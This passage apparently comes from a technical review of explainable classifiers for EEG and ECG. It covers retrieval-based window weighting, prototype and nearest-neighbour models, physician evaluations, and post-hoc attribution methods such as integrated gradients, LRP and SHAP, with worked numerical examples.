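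Han and colleagues already exclude overlapping stretches during training, as does a later forecasting method, *Semantics-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Time Series Forecasting* (2026). Their reason is different, because in forecasting a stretch that overlaps the input could reveal the values the model has to predict. RAxSS doesn't predict future values, so overlap doesn't create this problem, which may be why its designers allowed it.

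Another solution is a larger stride, which produces fewer overlapping windows. *Optimal Time-Series Motifs* (2015) notes that this risks missing matches. The correlation depends on alignment, so a spike near the start of one window will not match the same spike near the end of another. A small stride with an exclusion zone avoids both problems but needs a long enough recording. Eleven windows of 12.3 seconds with no overlap take up at least two and a quarter minutes. For a shorter recording, the program should show fewer matches instead of allowing overlap.

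### When repetition outweighs the decisive event

With an exclusion zone, support measures recurrence much more directly. It then becomes important whether recurrent windows deserve more weight. An event that happens three times in a recording has only two true matches, and ordinary background fills the other eight places on its leaderboard. If the true matches have a similarity of 0.9 and the rest 0.3, the event's support is

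(2 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.3) / 10 = 0.42

A background rhythm with ten matches that each score 0.9 has a support of 0.9. An event would have to occur at least eleven times to fill its list of ten matches with true ones.

The four windows from the earlier example show the effect on a recording's score. Their window scores are 0.9, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose that the high-scoring window is unusual, with a support of 0.5, and that the other three each have a support of 0.9. At τ = 0.2, the weight of the first window is

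exp(0.5 / 0.2) / (exp(0.5 / 0.2) + 3 × exp(0.9 / 0.2)) = 0.043

and each of the others has a weight of 0.319. The recording's score is 0.043 × 0.9 + 0.319 × (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.26. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the supports were the other way round, with 0.9 for the high-scoring window and 0.5 for the rest.

| Temperature | Weight of the 0.9 window when it is unusual | Recording's score when it is unusual | Recording's score when it is the one that recurs |
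|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.250 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| τ = 1 | 0.183 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| τ = 0.2 | 0.043 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.006 | 0.24 | 0.87 |

The network gives each window the same score in every case. With a threshold of 0.5, whether the electrode is classified as inside the onset zone depends on which windows repeat and on the temperature τ. When the high-scoring window is the unusual one, the electrode's score approaches 0.233 as τ approaches zero, which is the score it would have without that window.

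Reducing the first window's weight corrects an error if the patient moved and the network mistook the artefact for a discharge. This is the best argument for the method, since one-off artefacts are common and a plain average does not protect against them. But if the window contains the only seizure in the recording, reducing its weight suppresses the decisive evidence. Support cannot distinguish the two cases because in both, the window is unlike the rest of the recording.

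In long recordings, the method makes dilution worse. In the earlier example of an hour-long recording with one ten-second event, equal weights gave a score of 0.053 against a background of 0.050. If the event has a support of 0.5, the other windows have 0.9, and τ = 0.2, the event's weight falls to about a seventh of its equal-weight value and the recording's score falls to 0.0504. Even if the event had the higher support, at τ = 1 its weight could be at most 7.4 times that of another window, because supports can't differ by more than 2. For the score to reach 0.5, the event would need 320 times the weight of another window.

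Some artefacts gain weight because they repeat so exactly. All four centres in the dataset are in the United States, where mains electricity alternates at 60 Hz. Three cycles take exactly 50 milliseconds, so at 1,000 values per second a window dominated by mains hum has an almost perfect match ten strides later, and again wherever the hum returns. Averaging 24 values at a time removes about 78% of the hum's amplitude. If the step between averages is 12 values, the remaining hum appears as a spurious rhythm of about 23 Hz, which is just as repetitive.

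Brief discharges are at a further disadvantage, even when they recur often. A spike that lasts less than a tenth of a second takes up very little of a 12-second window. If two windows contain the same spike in the same place and their backgrounds are unrelated, the correlation between them roughly equals the share of each window's variance that comes from the spike. A spike that accounts for a fifth of the variance gives a correlation of about 0.2, so the ranking may place windows with a similar background above windows with the same discharge. Shorter windows would help because the spike would account for more of the variance.

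Yeh uses the same kind of comparison to detect anomalies, treating a window as suspicious if it is far from its nearest matches. The low similarity that reduces a window's weight in RAxSS would therefore raise its anomaly score. Yeh compares each window with its kth-nearest match because a repeated anomaly can have another anomaly as its closest match. In tuning on benchmark data from many fields, the best settings used 5 or 10 neighbours for single-channel series and 15 for series with several channels. A neurologist's approach resembles anomaly detection more than RAxSS, since a discharge has to stand out from the patient's own background to count. But some epileptic discharges recur many times an hour, and their repetition is useful evidence. A developer would have to know which kind of event identifies the disease before deciding whether to reward similarity.

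Some evidence from forecasting suggests that the most similar segments are not the most useful. *Which Histories Matter for Time Series Forecasting?* (2026) compares the retrieval rule from Han and colleagues with one trained to find past stretches whose continuations resemble the future being predicted. The trained rule had lower error in 22 of 24 conditions, and about a fifth lower overall. The paper compares only the retrieval rules, not complete forecasting systems, and includes no clinical classification task. Still, RAxSS has no comparable training signal for its retrieval step. It sets a window's support without using the label, and training can only adapt the network to the resulting weights.

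### Accuracy and missing tests

RAxSS was about as accurate as the method it extends. Javadov and colleagues report an AUC of 0.805, compared with 0.804 for their own reproduction of Stochastic Sparse Sampling. Given the spread of 0.07 between the reproduction's runs, an average over five has a standard error of about 0.03, roughly thirty times the difference. Five runs would not reveal a modest gain or loss. (The text describes five fixed random seeds, but the table of settings lists four.)

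The F1 results are less encouraging, with RAxSS scoring 0.697 and 0.728 against 0.744 for the reproduction. In the original experiments by Mootoo and colleagues, F1 had a standard deviation of about 0.03 between runs. If RAxSS varied as much, the gap of 0.016 could easily be due to chance, but the gap of 0.047 would be harder to attribute to it.

If the AUC is unchanged but the F1 is lower, the new weights may have moved some recording scores across the decision threshold without much changing their order. Choosing a new threshold on the validation data might recover the lost F1.

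Javadov and colleagues also kept the original split by channel instead of by patient, which probably inflates the results for both methods. The comparison between them is still reasonably fair, but the AUC of 0.805 is a poor estimate of performance on a new patient. The leaderboard does not add to this problem, because the program searches only the signal it is classifying. It therefore needs no data from other patients and can find matches even when a patient's recordings are unlike anyone else's.

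The case for RAxSS therefore rests on its explanations. In the abstract, Javadov and colleagues promise practitioners "greater transparency and explainability", but no clinician used the leaderboards in the study, and no experiment measured their faithfulness. They leave both to future work. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) describes retrieval for time-series classification as still "underexplored". Its method searches for matches in a set of learned features related to the classes instead of comparing raw signals.

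A developer could make the current design more informative without waiting for such studies. The software could show the equal-weight score beside the weighted one, so that clinicians can see whether repetition changed the result. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, a clinician should examine the windows that lost weight. The software could also show each match's window score. A window that scores 0.9 while its ten closest matches score about 0.2 is worth rechecking, because the network may have responded to a detail or an amplitude difference that the similarity measure ignored.

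Even then, the matches can't show whether patterns like this one usually come from diseased tissue, because all the windows in a recording come from one electrode whose status is unknown. Showing that requires recordings that experts have already labelled. *Explainable Interictal Epileptiform Discharge Detection Method Based on Scalp EEG* (2026) retrieves its matches from labelled training segments rather than from the same recording.

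## Comparing a segment with labelled cases from other patients

A clinician who sees a suspicious discharge may want to know how experts labelled similar discharges in other patients. Some classifiers store labelled cases from earlier patients, measure how closely a new signal resembles each one, and calculate the class from those similarities. A prototype model keeps a selected set of representative cases, while a nearest-neighbour model keeps every training case and uses only the closest few to classify the signal.

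### From similarity to a class

Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, describe ProtoPMed-EEG, a prototype model for EEG recorded in intensive care. It sorts 50-second segments into six classes: seizure, four patterns of repeated discharges or rhythmic slow waves, and "other". A neural network turns each ten-second piece into 255 numbers, called features, and the program joins the five sets into one list of 1,275. Each prototype is a list of the same length. The similarity between a segment with features f and a prototype p is

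s = 64 × (f · p) / (|f| × |p|)

This is the cosine similarity multiplied by 64, so identical features score 64 and unrelated ones score 0. The model has 45 prototypes, and each has a weight w for every class. The score for class c is

w₁c × s₁ + w₂c × s₂ + … + w₄₅c × s₄₅

A softmax converts the six scores into probabilities. The weights start at +1 for a prototype's own class and −1 for the others, and training adjusts them. Each class has five prototypes of its own. The other 15 are each shared by two classes, because many EEGs lie between two patterns.

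At regular points in training, the program replaces each prototype with the features of the most similar real segment. The candidates are limited to 10,641 segments with at least 20 expert votes each. Every term in the sum then corresponds to an EEG that a clinician can open and read.

Tang, Donnelly and colleagues (2025), in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, use nearest neighbours to detect interictal epileptiform discharges, the brief sharp waves between seizures that help neurologists diagnose epilepsy. Eight physicians voted on whether each one-second EEG contained a discharge, and the label is the share who said yes. The model, ProtoEEG-kNN, compares a new EEG with all 12,411 training examples, takes the ten most similar, and averages their labels:

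score = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y₁₀) / 10

Suppose that, of the ten neighbours, three have all eight votes, four have seven, two have five and one has two. The score is (3 × 1 + 4 × 0.875 + 2 × 0.625 + 0.25) / 10 = 0.80. The ten neighbours count equally, however similar they are to the segment, and the eleventh does not affect the score.

Neither design was less accurate than the network it was built on. ProtoPMed-EEG had an average AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.89 for the conventional network that supplied its starting weights. ProtoEEG-kNN reached 0.876, compared with 0.844 for SpikeNet, the discharge detector it adapts. The ProtoEEG-kNN figure comes from one dataset with one split into training and test patients, so the model's performance at another hospital is unknown.

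### The argument for building the explanation in

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and co-author of both EEG papers, is a leading advocate of models that need no separate explanation method. Barnett and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods only approximate a model's reasoning, and that different methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In a prototype model, the similarities on the screen are the numbers the model used to compute its result, so the team claims "perfect fidelity" for the explanation.

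The claim is correct for the sum over all 45 prototypes, but the ProtoPMed-EEG interface displays three at a time. At the starting weights, a segment's seizure score rises with its similarity to ten prototypes and falls with its similarity to the other 35, so a clinician who sees only three can't tell whether they decided the result. A small increase in similarity to one seizure prototype, from 57.6 to 58.2, also multiplies the odds of seizure by about 3.3 at these weights, though both values would look like a close match.

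ProtoEEG-kNN comes nearer to the ideal. Anyone who has the ten neighbours and their labels can recalculate the score by hand, and no other case affects the average. (The illustrations in the paper show only five neighbours, which is half of the calculation.)

In both systems, however, the explanation is exact only for the steps after the network has produced its features. In ProtoPMed-EEG, those features come from the conventional network without its final layer, trained further, and this part is as opaque as before. A clinician can see how the similarity scores led to "seizure" but, as Barnett and colleagues acknowledge, must still infer how much amplitude, or the distance between peaks, counted towards each score.

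### A distance that clinicians can't inspect

The gap matters because a network and a person can disagree about what looks alike. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with photographs of birds and ProtoPNet, the image classifier on which these EEG models are based. They first altered small areas of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. The network still classified the species correctly, but it matched a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's belly, with a very high similarity score.

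Their other experiment is closer to the problems a hospital faces. They compressed the training photographs of half the species, as might happen if the data came from two sources. Compressed test photographs of those species closely matched the expected prototypes. When the researchers used the uncompressed originals instead, which look almost the same to a person, the similarity scores fell sharply. The network had been relying partly on traces of compression, and a viewer could not have known this from the side-by-side pictures.

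An amplifier or filter could have the same effect on EEG. If most of the stored seizures were recorded on one ward's equipment, a new segment from that ward might match them because of the equipment. A neurologist comparing the traces would see two seizures and approve the match. Hoffmann and colleagues used pictures of birds and did not test physiological signals, but they warn that such errors would be harder to notice in medical images. Training on deliberately altered images made their networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

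Barnett and colleagues checked their feature space by counting how many of a test segment's ten nearest neighbours shared its majority label. The average was 71%, compared with 65% for the conventional network. For seizures it was only 31%, so most of the EEGs the model placed nearest to a seizure had a different majority label. The measure also can't detect the equipment problem, because neighbours that match for the wrong reason may still have the right label.

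ProtoEEG-kNN offers a partial remedy by adding quantities that a clinician can read from the trace. For each of the 37 EEG channels, the similarity is

λ₁ × learned features + λ₂ × range + λ₃ × variance + λ₄ × spectrum

Each term measures similarity in that respect, and the four weights are positive and sum to 1. Tang and colleagues say in a published reply to reviewers that they chose the three readable quantities on the advice of experts. The range, from a channel's lowest to its highest value, favours matches of similar amplitude. Variance separates erratic activity from a flat background, and the spectrum, the strength of each frequency, reflects sharpness and rhythm. The program then averages over channels, giving more weight to those where SpikeNet detects a discharge from that channel alone.

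Unlike the correlation used in RAxSS, this measure accounts for amplitude through range and variance, and its spectrum term does not depend on where in the window a spike falls.

The range term is sensitive to artefacts. It is calculated by dividing the difference between two ranges by the spread of ranges in the training data, then subtracting the result from 1. If an artefact stretched that spread to 2,000 microvolts, a discharge of 100 microvolts and one of 200 would have a range similarity of 0.95, and amplitude would hardly affect the ranking.

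The readable quantities also can't replace the learned features. A nearest-neighbour model that used only range, variance and spectrum had an AUC of 0.733, compared with 0.885 for the learned features without the readable quantities or the channel weights. The full model had an AUC of 0.876, so adding them lowers the AUC only slightly. Tang and colleagues show examples in which they improve the matches, but no physician compared matches made with and without them.

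### How physicians ranked the matches

To test whether matches look right to experts, Tang and colleagues asked four board-certified neurologists and one physician in specialist EEG training to rank four candidate matches for each of 100 EEGs by similarity. Three of the candidates were each the top match from a different model: ProtoEEG-kNN, an older nearest-neighbour method called Deep kNN, and a prototype model called EEG-ProtoPNet. The fourth was a random EEG with the same label as the original. The physicians did not know which method had produced which candidate, and the order of the candidates varied.

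| Source of the match | AUC of the model | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoEEG-kNN | 0.876 | 47.4% |
| Deep kNN | 0.805 | 37.0% |
| Random case with the same label | – | 10.4% |
| EEG-ProtoPNet | 0.866 | 5.2% |

EEG-ProtoPNet was nearly as accurate as ProtoEEG-kNN, yet the physicians preferred a random case to its matches. Deep kNN was much less accurate, but the physicians ranked its matches far higher than EEG-ProtoPNet's. A developer therefore can't infer from a model's accuracy that clinicians will find its examples relevant.

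EEG-ProtoPNet, the prototype model that failed, is an earlier stage of ProtoEEG-kNN and has the same feature network and similarity formula. The final step replaces the prototypes with the whole training set, so the improvement from 5% to 47% comes mainly from having more cases to choose from. Discharges vary greatly in shape and location, and a small set may contain nothing close to a given one. Training also pushes prototypes apart to avoid duplicates, which may favour unusual examples. The random case had the advantage that its label always matched that of the original.

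Even so, the physicians ranked another candidate above ProtoEEG-kNN's match more than half the time. We also can't tell from the rankings whether the top candidate was a good match or only the best of four. The study used only EEGs on which at least six of the eight voters had seen a discharge. The voters disagreed about 81% of the EEGs in the dataset, so the study leaves out many of the cases for which a clinician would most want a comparison.

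### Prototypes for the ECG

*ProtoECGNet* (Sethi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) matches its prototypes to the way cardiologists read an ECG. A prototype covers the full ten seconds for 16 rhythm labels, 0.94 seconds for 52 labels that depend on wave shape, and the whole twelve-lead tracing for three diffuse abnormalities. The average AUC over all 71 labels was 0.925, compared with 0.922 for the best conventional network in the study.

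A cardiologist and an internist rated how well each prototype represented its diagnosis on a scale from 1 to 5. The cardiologist's average was 4.3 and the internist's was 3.6. Both rated the signals as clear. These averages probably overstate how representative the prototypes are, because the researchers excluded ECGs that the physicians identified as mislabelled, whereas clinicians using the model would see mislabelled prototypes alongside the rest.

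The highlighting in ProtoECGNet also needs some caution, because signal outside the highlighted area can affect the match. For rhythm labels, the display highlights lead II to help the viewer, although the model receives all twelve leads. For wave shapes, it highlights the matching 0.94 seconds, but the features for that stretch come from a ResNet18, a standard image network whose layers combine information from neighbouring positions. With the usual layer sizes, these features can depend on about five seconds of signal, so a beat outside the highlight could have influenced the match.

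ProtoECGNet learns its prototypes from labelled ECGs. *ProtoSSL* (Song, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) instead learns 1,000 prototypes from more than eight million ECGs without using their labels. For a new task, it assigns each diagnosis the 14 prototypes that best separate patients with the diagnosis from those without it. It then replaces each prototype with the most similar real ECG labelled with that diagnosis.

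The researchers compared these prototypes with ones learned directly from labels. Seven final-year medical students from one US school reviewed 20 ECGs, five for each of four diagnoses: anterior heart attack, left and right bundle branch block, and premature ventricular beats. For each ECG, the students first saw one prototype from each model, without knowing which model it came from, and judged whether each was a good example of the diagnosis. They then saw each prototype beside the patient's ECG and judged whether the match was convincing.

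| Share of "yes" answers | ProtoSSL | Learned from labels | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good example of the diagnosis | 91.4% | 66.4% | 25 points (14 to 36) |
| Convincing match with the patient's ECG | 82.9% | 67.9% | 15 points (5 to 25) |

The p-value was 0.0156 for both questions, the lowest the test can give with seven people, which means every student rated ProtoSSL higher on both. Agreement on individual ECGs was much weaker, with a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The intervals reflect differences between students but not between ECGs, so a different set of 20 ECGs could give a noticeably different result.

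The more accurate model again had the less convincing examples. On this dataset, the label-trained model had an AUC of 0.900, compared with 0.881 for ProtoSSL. Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels favours patterns that separate the classes, even if they are not clear examples of a diagnosis. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it.

Both models had classified all 20 ECGs correctly. Neither this study nor the EEG ranking covers convincing matches that support a wrong diagnosis, which are a harder problem for clinicians. They also don't show whether matches improve a reader's decisions. Barnett and colleagues examined that question in a separate reader study.

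### What to show and what to store

Where possible, the screen should show every case used in the calculation. For ProtoEEG-kNN, that means all ten neighbours with their labels, perhaps with the closest three enlarged. A prototype model has too many terms to show them all, so its display should at least give the share of the class score that comes from the cases shown. The ProtoPMed-EEG interface lists each displayed prototype's similarity, weight and contribution, so software could calculate that share.

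Showing only the nearest cases can hide evidence for another diagnosis. If the three nearest prototypes are all seizures, the reader can't see how close the best alternative was. ProtoPMed-EEG lets the user switch to the nearest prototype from each of the three highest-scoring classes. This seems the better default, since the reader can judge which pattern the segment most resembles without knowing what a similarity of 57 means. For a nearest-neighbour model, the equivalent is to show the closest case with the opposite label and its place in the ranking. An opposite-label case ranked eleventh gives more reason to doubt the prediction than one ranked five-hundredth.

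The experts' vote count should appear beside each neighbour, because an average can hide where they disagreed. A score of 0.5 from ProtoEEG-kNN could come from ten neighbours on which the experts split four to four, or from five unanimous discharges and five unanimous non-discharges. The first result suggests that experts would also disagree about the new EEG, while the second suggests that the model can't tell two clear patterns apart. Vote shares also improve the model's estimate of disagreement. ProtoEEG-kNN's scores accounted for 53% of the variation in the experts' votes, compared with 21% for the prototype version. An earlier model, *ProtoEEGNet* (2023), treated each possible vote count from zero to eight as a separate class so that some prototypes would represent disputed cases.

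Every match also shows one patient's signal during another patient's care. Staff can check each case and its consent in a library of 45 prototypes, but ProtoEEG-kNN may display any of 12,411 cases, which are much harder to check. Removing names may not make the signals anonymous. ProtoSSL trains its network to give similar features to two ECGs from the same person, which works only if an ECG carries information about whose it is. If a patient withdraws consent, a hospital can immediately delete their cases from a nearest-neighbour library, but the feature network will still have learned from them.

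Computing time is a minor concern. Tang and colleagues report that 2,000 EEGs take about six seconds with the full library and two seconds with prototypes, and that the time grows in proportion to the library's size. They suggest removing near-duplicates or extra segments from the same patient if speed matters, though this could make the matches worse. Removing a patient's extra segments also helps because ten neighbours from one person are much weaker evidence than ten from different people.

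A hospital can keep the library relevant by adding local cases to a nearest-neighbour model without retraining the network, but each case needs a reliable label, and ProtoEEG-kNN needed eight physicians to label its cases. ProtoSSL can adapt to a new set of diagnoses with as few as 256 labelled ECGs. With so few, a rare diagnosis may have only one or two possible examples, and the program must display one of them even if it is noisy or atypical. Updating the feature network changes every similarity, so the hospital has to recompute the stored features. It must also keep the old version if it wants to reproduce an earlier explanation.

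## Attributing a finished model's prediction to segments

A developer has to build prototypes or window contributions into a classifier from the start, and neither shows which part of a 12-second window raised the window's score. Post-hoc attribution methods work on a finished network and can rate the importance of anything from a single time point to a whole hour. Some use the network's gradients, while others replace parts of the signal and measure how the prediction changes.

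### Gradients and the path from a reference

Let F(x) be a network's score for one class given a signal x, and let xᵢ be the signal's value at one time point in one channel. The gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when xᵢ alone changes slightly. Software can calculate it for every point in one backward pass through the network. The gradient measures sensitivity, not contribution. A common alternative, gradient times input, multiplies it by the signal:

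xᵢ × ∂F/∂xᵢ

For a simple weighted sum, these products add up to the score. For a neural network they usually don't.

Both methods fail when a score levels off. Suppose a network's score for a heart attack rises in proportion to ST elevation, reaches 0.9 at 0.2 mV and stays there. For a patient with 0.3 mV, a slight change in elevation doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and both methods give the elevation no credit, although it produced the entire score.

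Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoids this problem with a reference input x′. The program moves in a straight line from the reference to the real signal and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a reference of 0 mV in the example, the gradient is 4.5 per millivolt for the first two-thirds of the path and zero for the rest. The average gradient is 3 per millivolt, and multiplying it by the 0.3 mV difference from the reference gives the full 0.9. The values for all points add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

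Software has to approximate the integral with a limited number of steps, so the sum needs checking. *CardioLoom* (2026) used 128 points on the path for its ECG model and compared the sum of the attributions with the actual change in score. This check catches only numerical errors, since many other ways of dividing the same total would also pass it.

### Passing the score back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides the score among the neurons of the layer below, then repeats this until it reaches the signal. In a common version, ε-LRP, neuron i receives this share of the relevance Rⱼ of neuron j:

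zᵢⱼ / (z₁ⱼ + z₂ⱼ + … + ε) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is neuron i's activation times the weight of its connection to neuron j, and ε is a small number that keeps the division stable. The relevance in each layer adds up to the output score, except for what ε and the network's constant terms absorb.

DeepLIFT follows the same scheme but works with differences from a reference. If neuron i sends z′ᵢⱼ when the network processes the reference, its share is

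(zᵢⱼ − z′ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ(zₖⱼ − z′ₖⱼ)

DeepLIFT's attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), as with integrated gradients, but without the many steps along a path. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that the two methods agree within a single layer. They can differ across a whole network. DeepLIFT's result depends on how the layers are arranged, so it can give different maps for two networks that always return the same outputs, according to *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024). *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) reports that DeepLIFT can also behave erratically in networks that multiply signals together.

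ε-LRP is closely related to gradient times input. As *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) shows, the two are identical if one replaces the slope at each neuron with the ratio of its output to its input. Multiplying by the signal in this way tends to favour tall waves, which is why Gumpfer and colleagues also tested versions that keep only the signal's sign.

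Two other gradient methods are common in ECG research. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the signal. Grad-CAM weights the features in a late layer by their effect on the score and maps where they are active, so its resolution is limited to that layer's. In *ExECG*, Jang and Jo (2026) ran six methods on one ECG, using a network that detects atrial fibrillation. Grad-CAM, a guided version of it, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient all highlighted the region of the P wave, which is often absent in this condition. Integrated gradients and another variant, Grad-CAM++, highlighted other regions. Jang and Jo take the agreement as a sign that the network relies on the P wave. However, the four methods that agree all use gradients at or near the real signal, so their results are not independent evidence.

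### Replacing segments: LIME and Shapley values

Other methods need only the model's predictions. The software divides the recording into segments, replaces some of them with a neutral signal and runs the model again. Occlusion replaces one segment at a time. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) replaces many different combinations and fits a linear formula to the predictions:

F ≈ b + c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ

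Here sₖ is 1 if segment k keeps its real signal and 0 if it doesn't. Versions closer to the original recording get more weight in the fit, and the coefficients c₁ to cₙ are the explanation.

A Shapley value is a segment's average effect over every order in which the program could restore the real segments to the reference. For segment k it is

φₖ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S with k) − v(S))

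The sum runs over every set S of the other segments, |S| is the number of segments in S, and v(S) is the prediction when only the segments in S keep their real signal. SHAP is a widely used family of methods for calculating or estimating Shapley values.

In a hypothetical example, a 30-second EEG is divided into three segments. Segment A contains a clear discharge, B a weaker one of the same kind, and C normal background. The model's prediction is 0.70 for the real recording and 0.10 for the reference.

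| Real segments | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.70 |

There are six possible orders, and a segment's effect depends on which segments the program has already restored:

| Order of restoring | Effect of A | Effect of B | Effect of C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +0.60 | +0.06 | −0.06 | 0.60 |
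| A, C, B | +0.60 | +0.06 | −0.06 | 0.60 |
| B, A, C | +0.36 | +0.30 | −0.06 | 0.60 |
| B, C, A | +0.36 | +0.30 | −0.06 | 0.60 |
| C, A, B | +0.54 | +0.06 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| C, B, A | +0.36 | +0.24 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.47 | +0.17 | −0.04 | 0.60 |

The Shapley values add up to 0.60, the gap between 0.70 and 0.10, because the effects in each row add up to that gap. B raises the prediction by 0.30 when it comes first but by only 0.06 after A, since a second discharge adds little once the model has the first. Occlusion measures only each segment's effect when it comes last, so it would give 0.36, 0.06 and −0.06, leaving 0.24 of the gap unexplained. A LIME fit that weighted all eight versions equally would give 0.465, 0.165 and −0.045, which are close to the Shapley values but add up to 0.585.

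A built-in additive score is also a sum, but all its terms come from the patient's own recording. Seven of the eight recordings used to compute the Shapley values are artificial, so those values also depend on how the model responds to signals that no patient produced.

The two sums agree when the model scores each window separately and the weights are fixed. Replacing a window that scores p with one that scores r then lowers the recording's score by w(p − r), whatever the other windows contain, so this is the window's Shapley value. When r is the neutral score, it is also the contribution measured from that score. In the earlier four-window example, the window that scored 0.9 contributed +0.100 with r = 0.5. If the network gave the replacement signal a score of 0.05, its Shapley value would be +0.213. For an additive model, this formula avoids thousands of extra predictions. For other models,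 one Shapley value can average very different effects, such as those from 0.06 to 0.30 for B.

### Attention weights

Transformers, such as the PatchTST network that scores windows in Stochastic Sparse Sampling, calculate attention weights as part of every prediction, and developers sometimes display these as an explanation. For a given position in the signal, the network computes a list of numbers q, known as the query. It also computes a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ for each position j. The weight on position j is

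αⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q · kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the query. The layer's output is the mixture α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ.

The weight is vⱼ's share of the mixture. As with the tissue slides in *Additive MIL*, a segment with a high weight may be evidence against the class. The weights always sum to 1, even if no segment contains anything relevant. A transformer also produces separate weights for each of several parallel units in every layer, so the developer has to select or average them. After the first layer, each position already contains information from the others. Attention weights require no extra computation, but they are a weak basis for attributing a prediction to a segment, and they can change when the developer retrains the same network.

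### Choosing the segments

The size of a segment limits what any of these methods can show. If segments are shorter than the event, replacing one may leave enough of the event to keep the prediction unchanged. If they are much longer, the reader still has to search inside them for the event.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of setting segment boundaries. One used equal lengths, and most of the others placed boundaries at change points, where the signal's behaviour shifts. The tests covered four classifiers and five datasets, including one of eye-movement signals but none of ECG or EEG. The number of segments mattered more than how their boundaries were set, and equal lengths usually did at least as well as the algorithms that needed more computation.

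Segments of unequal length need a correction. If every time point gets its segment's full value, a long segment is counted once for each of its points and the map no longer adds up to the right total. Papadeas and colleagues divide each segment's value by its number of points, which improved most results where lengths were uneven.

An ECG has natural boundaries for segments. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) divides the time between successive R peaks into quarters, which roughly match the ST segment, T wave, P wave and PQ segment, and adds up the integrated gradients in each. R peaks are easy to find even when a person is moving, unlike the other waves. The network recognised seven activities, from sitting to running, in ECGs from 54 people, and the quarters with the T and P waves usually contributed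 most. But the quarters match the waves less well as the heart speeds up, because a QRS complex lasting 0.1 seconds takes up a tenth of the cycle at 60 beats per minute and a quarter of it at 150.

Equal windows therefore seem a sensible default for EEG and other long recordings. When guidelines tie an ECG diagnosis to one part of the beat, cardiologists can more easily check segments based on the beat.

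### Choosing the reference and the replacement signal

A signal of zeros is the default reference in some software, and *CardioLoom* uses it. Getnet and colleagues object that no heart produces such a signal, and that cardiologists look for departures from a normal ECG, such as a missing P wave. The formula for integrated gradients supports their objection, because where the P wave is missing, the signal is close to zero, so xᵢ − x′ᵢ is also close to zero and the method can give the absence almost no credit. With a normal beat as the reference, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is no longer close to zero there, so the absence can receive credit.

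The beats of the reference and the target signal have to line up, or the comparison will produce spurious differences. Getnet and colleagues use an ECG recorded at rest and shift it by up to one heartbeat, to the position where its product with the target signal is largest in absolute value. But a shift can't correct for a difference in heart rate. If the resting heart beats 60 times a minute and the exercising heart 120 times, every second exercise beat falls where the reference has none. The study shows where the attributions fall but does not test whether this reference makes them more faithful.

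An average of the training signals is another option. Papadeas and colleagues found that it usually performed about as well as zeros, and was better in most of the few cases with a clear difference. Their signals were already mostly aligned in time, but averaging unaligned ECG or EEG recordings would cancel most of the waves and leave a nearly flat line.

A reference recording from another patient is realistic, but the explanation also reflects that patient's peculiarities. GradientSHAP reduces this problem by averaging over many randomly chosen references, as *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) describes. The attributions then explain how the prediction differs from the average prediction for those references. The choice of patients can still matter. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) kept the sample fixed and changed the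 reference set ten times. Several segment-based methods gave fairly stable maps, while those from KernelSHAP, a general-purpose method, varied most.

For EEG, noise can serve as a reference. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) compares zeros with random noise that has the mean and variance of the training data. The noise has the usual amplitude but lacks the rhythms, so the attributions highlight the organised patterns in the signal.

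Replacing only some segments can make the signal jump where original and replaced segments meet. The jumps at either end of a block of zeros, for example, can resemble sharp waves, and the network may respond to them. *ShapeX* (2025) avoids this by replacing the segment with a straight line between its two ends, but on an ECG a long straight line looks like a stopped heart. Queen, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2023), in *Encoding Time-Series Explanations through Self-Supervised Model Behavior Consistency*, instead trained a copy of the network on partly masked signals to make such signals familiar to it. Their explanation describes the original network only to the extent that the copy behaves like it.

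### Negative values and cost

*CardioLoom* displays only the values that support the diagnosis. This gives a simpler picture, but in the three-segment example it would show 0.47 and 0.17, which add up to more than the whole gap, and hide the evidence against the diagnosis. The EEG study with the noise reference averages absolute values, which would make segment C look like weak evidence for the diagnosis. Absolute values are adequate for showing which channels a network uses, but a clinician checking a diagnosis needs to see whether each value is positive or negative.

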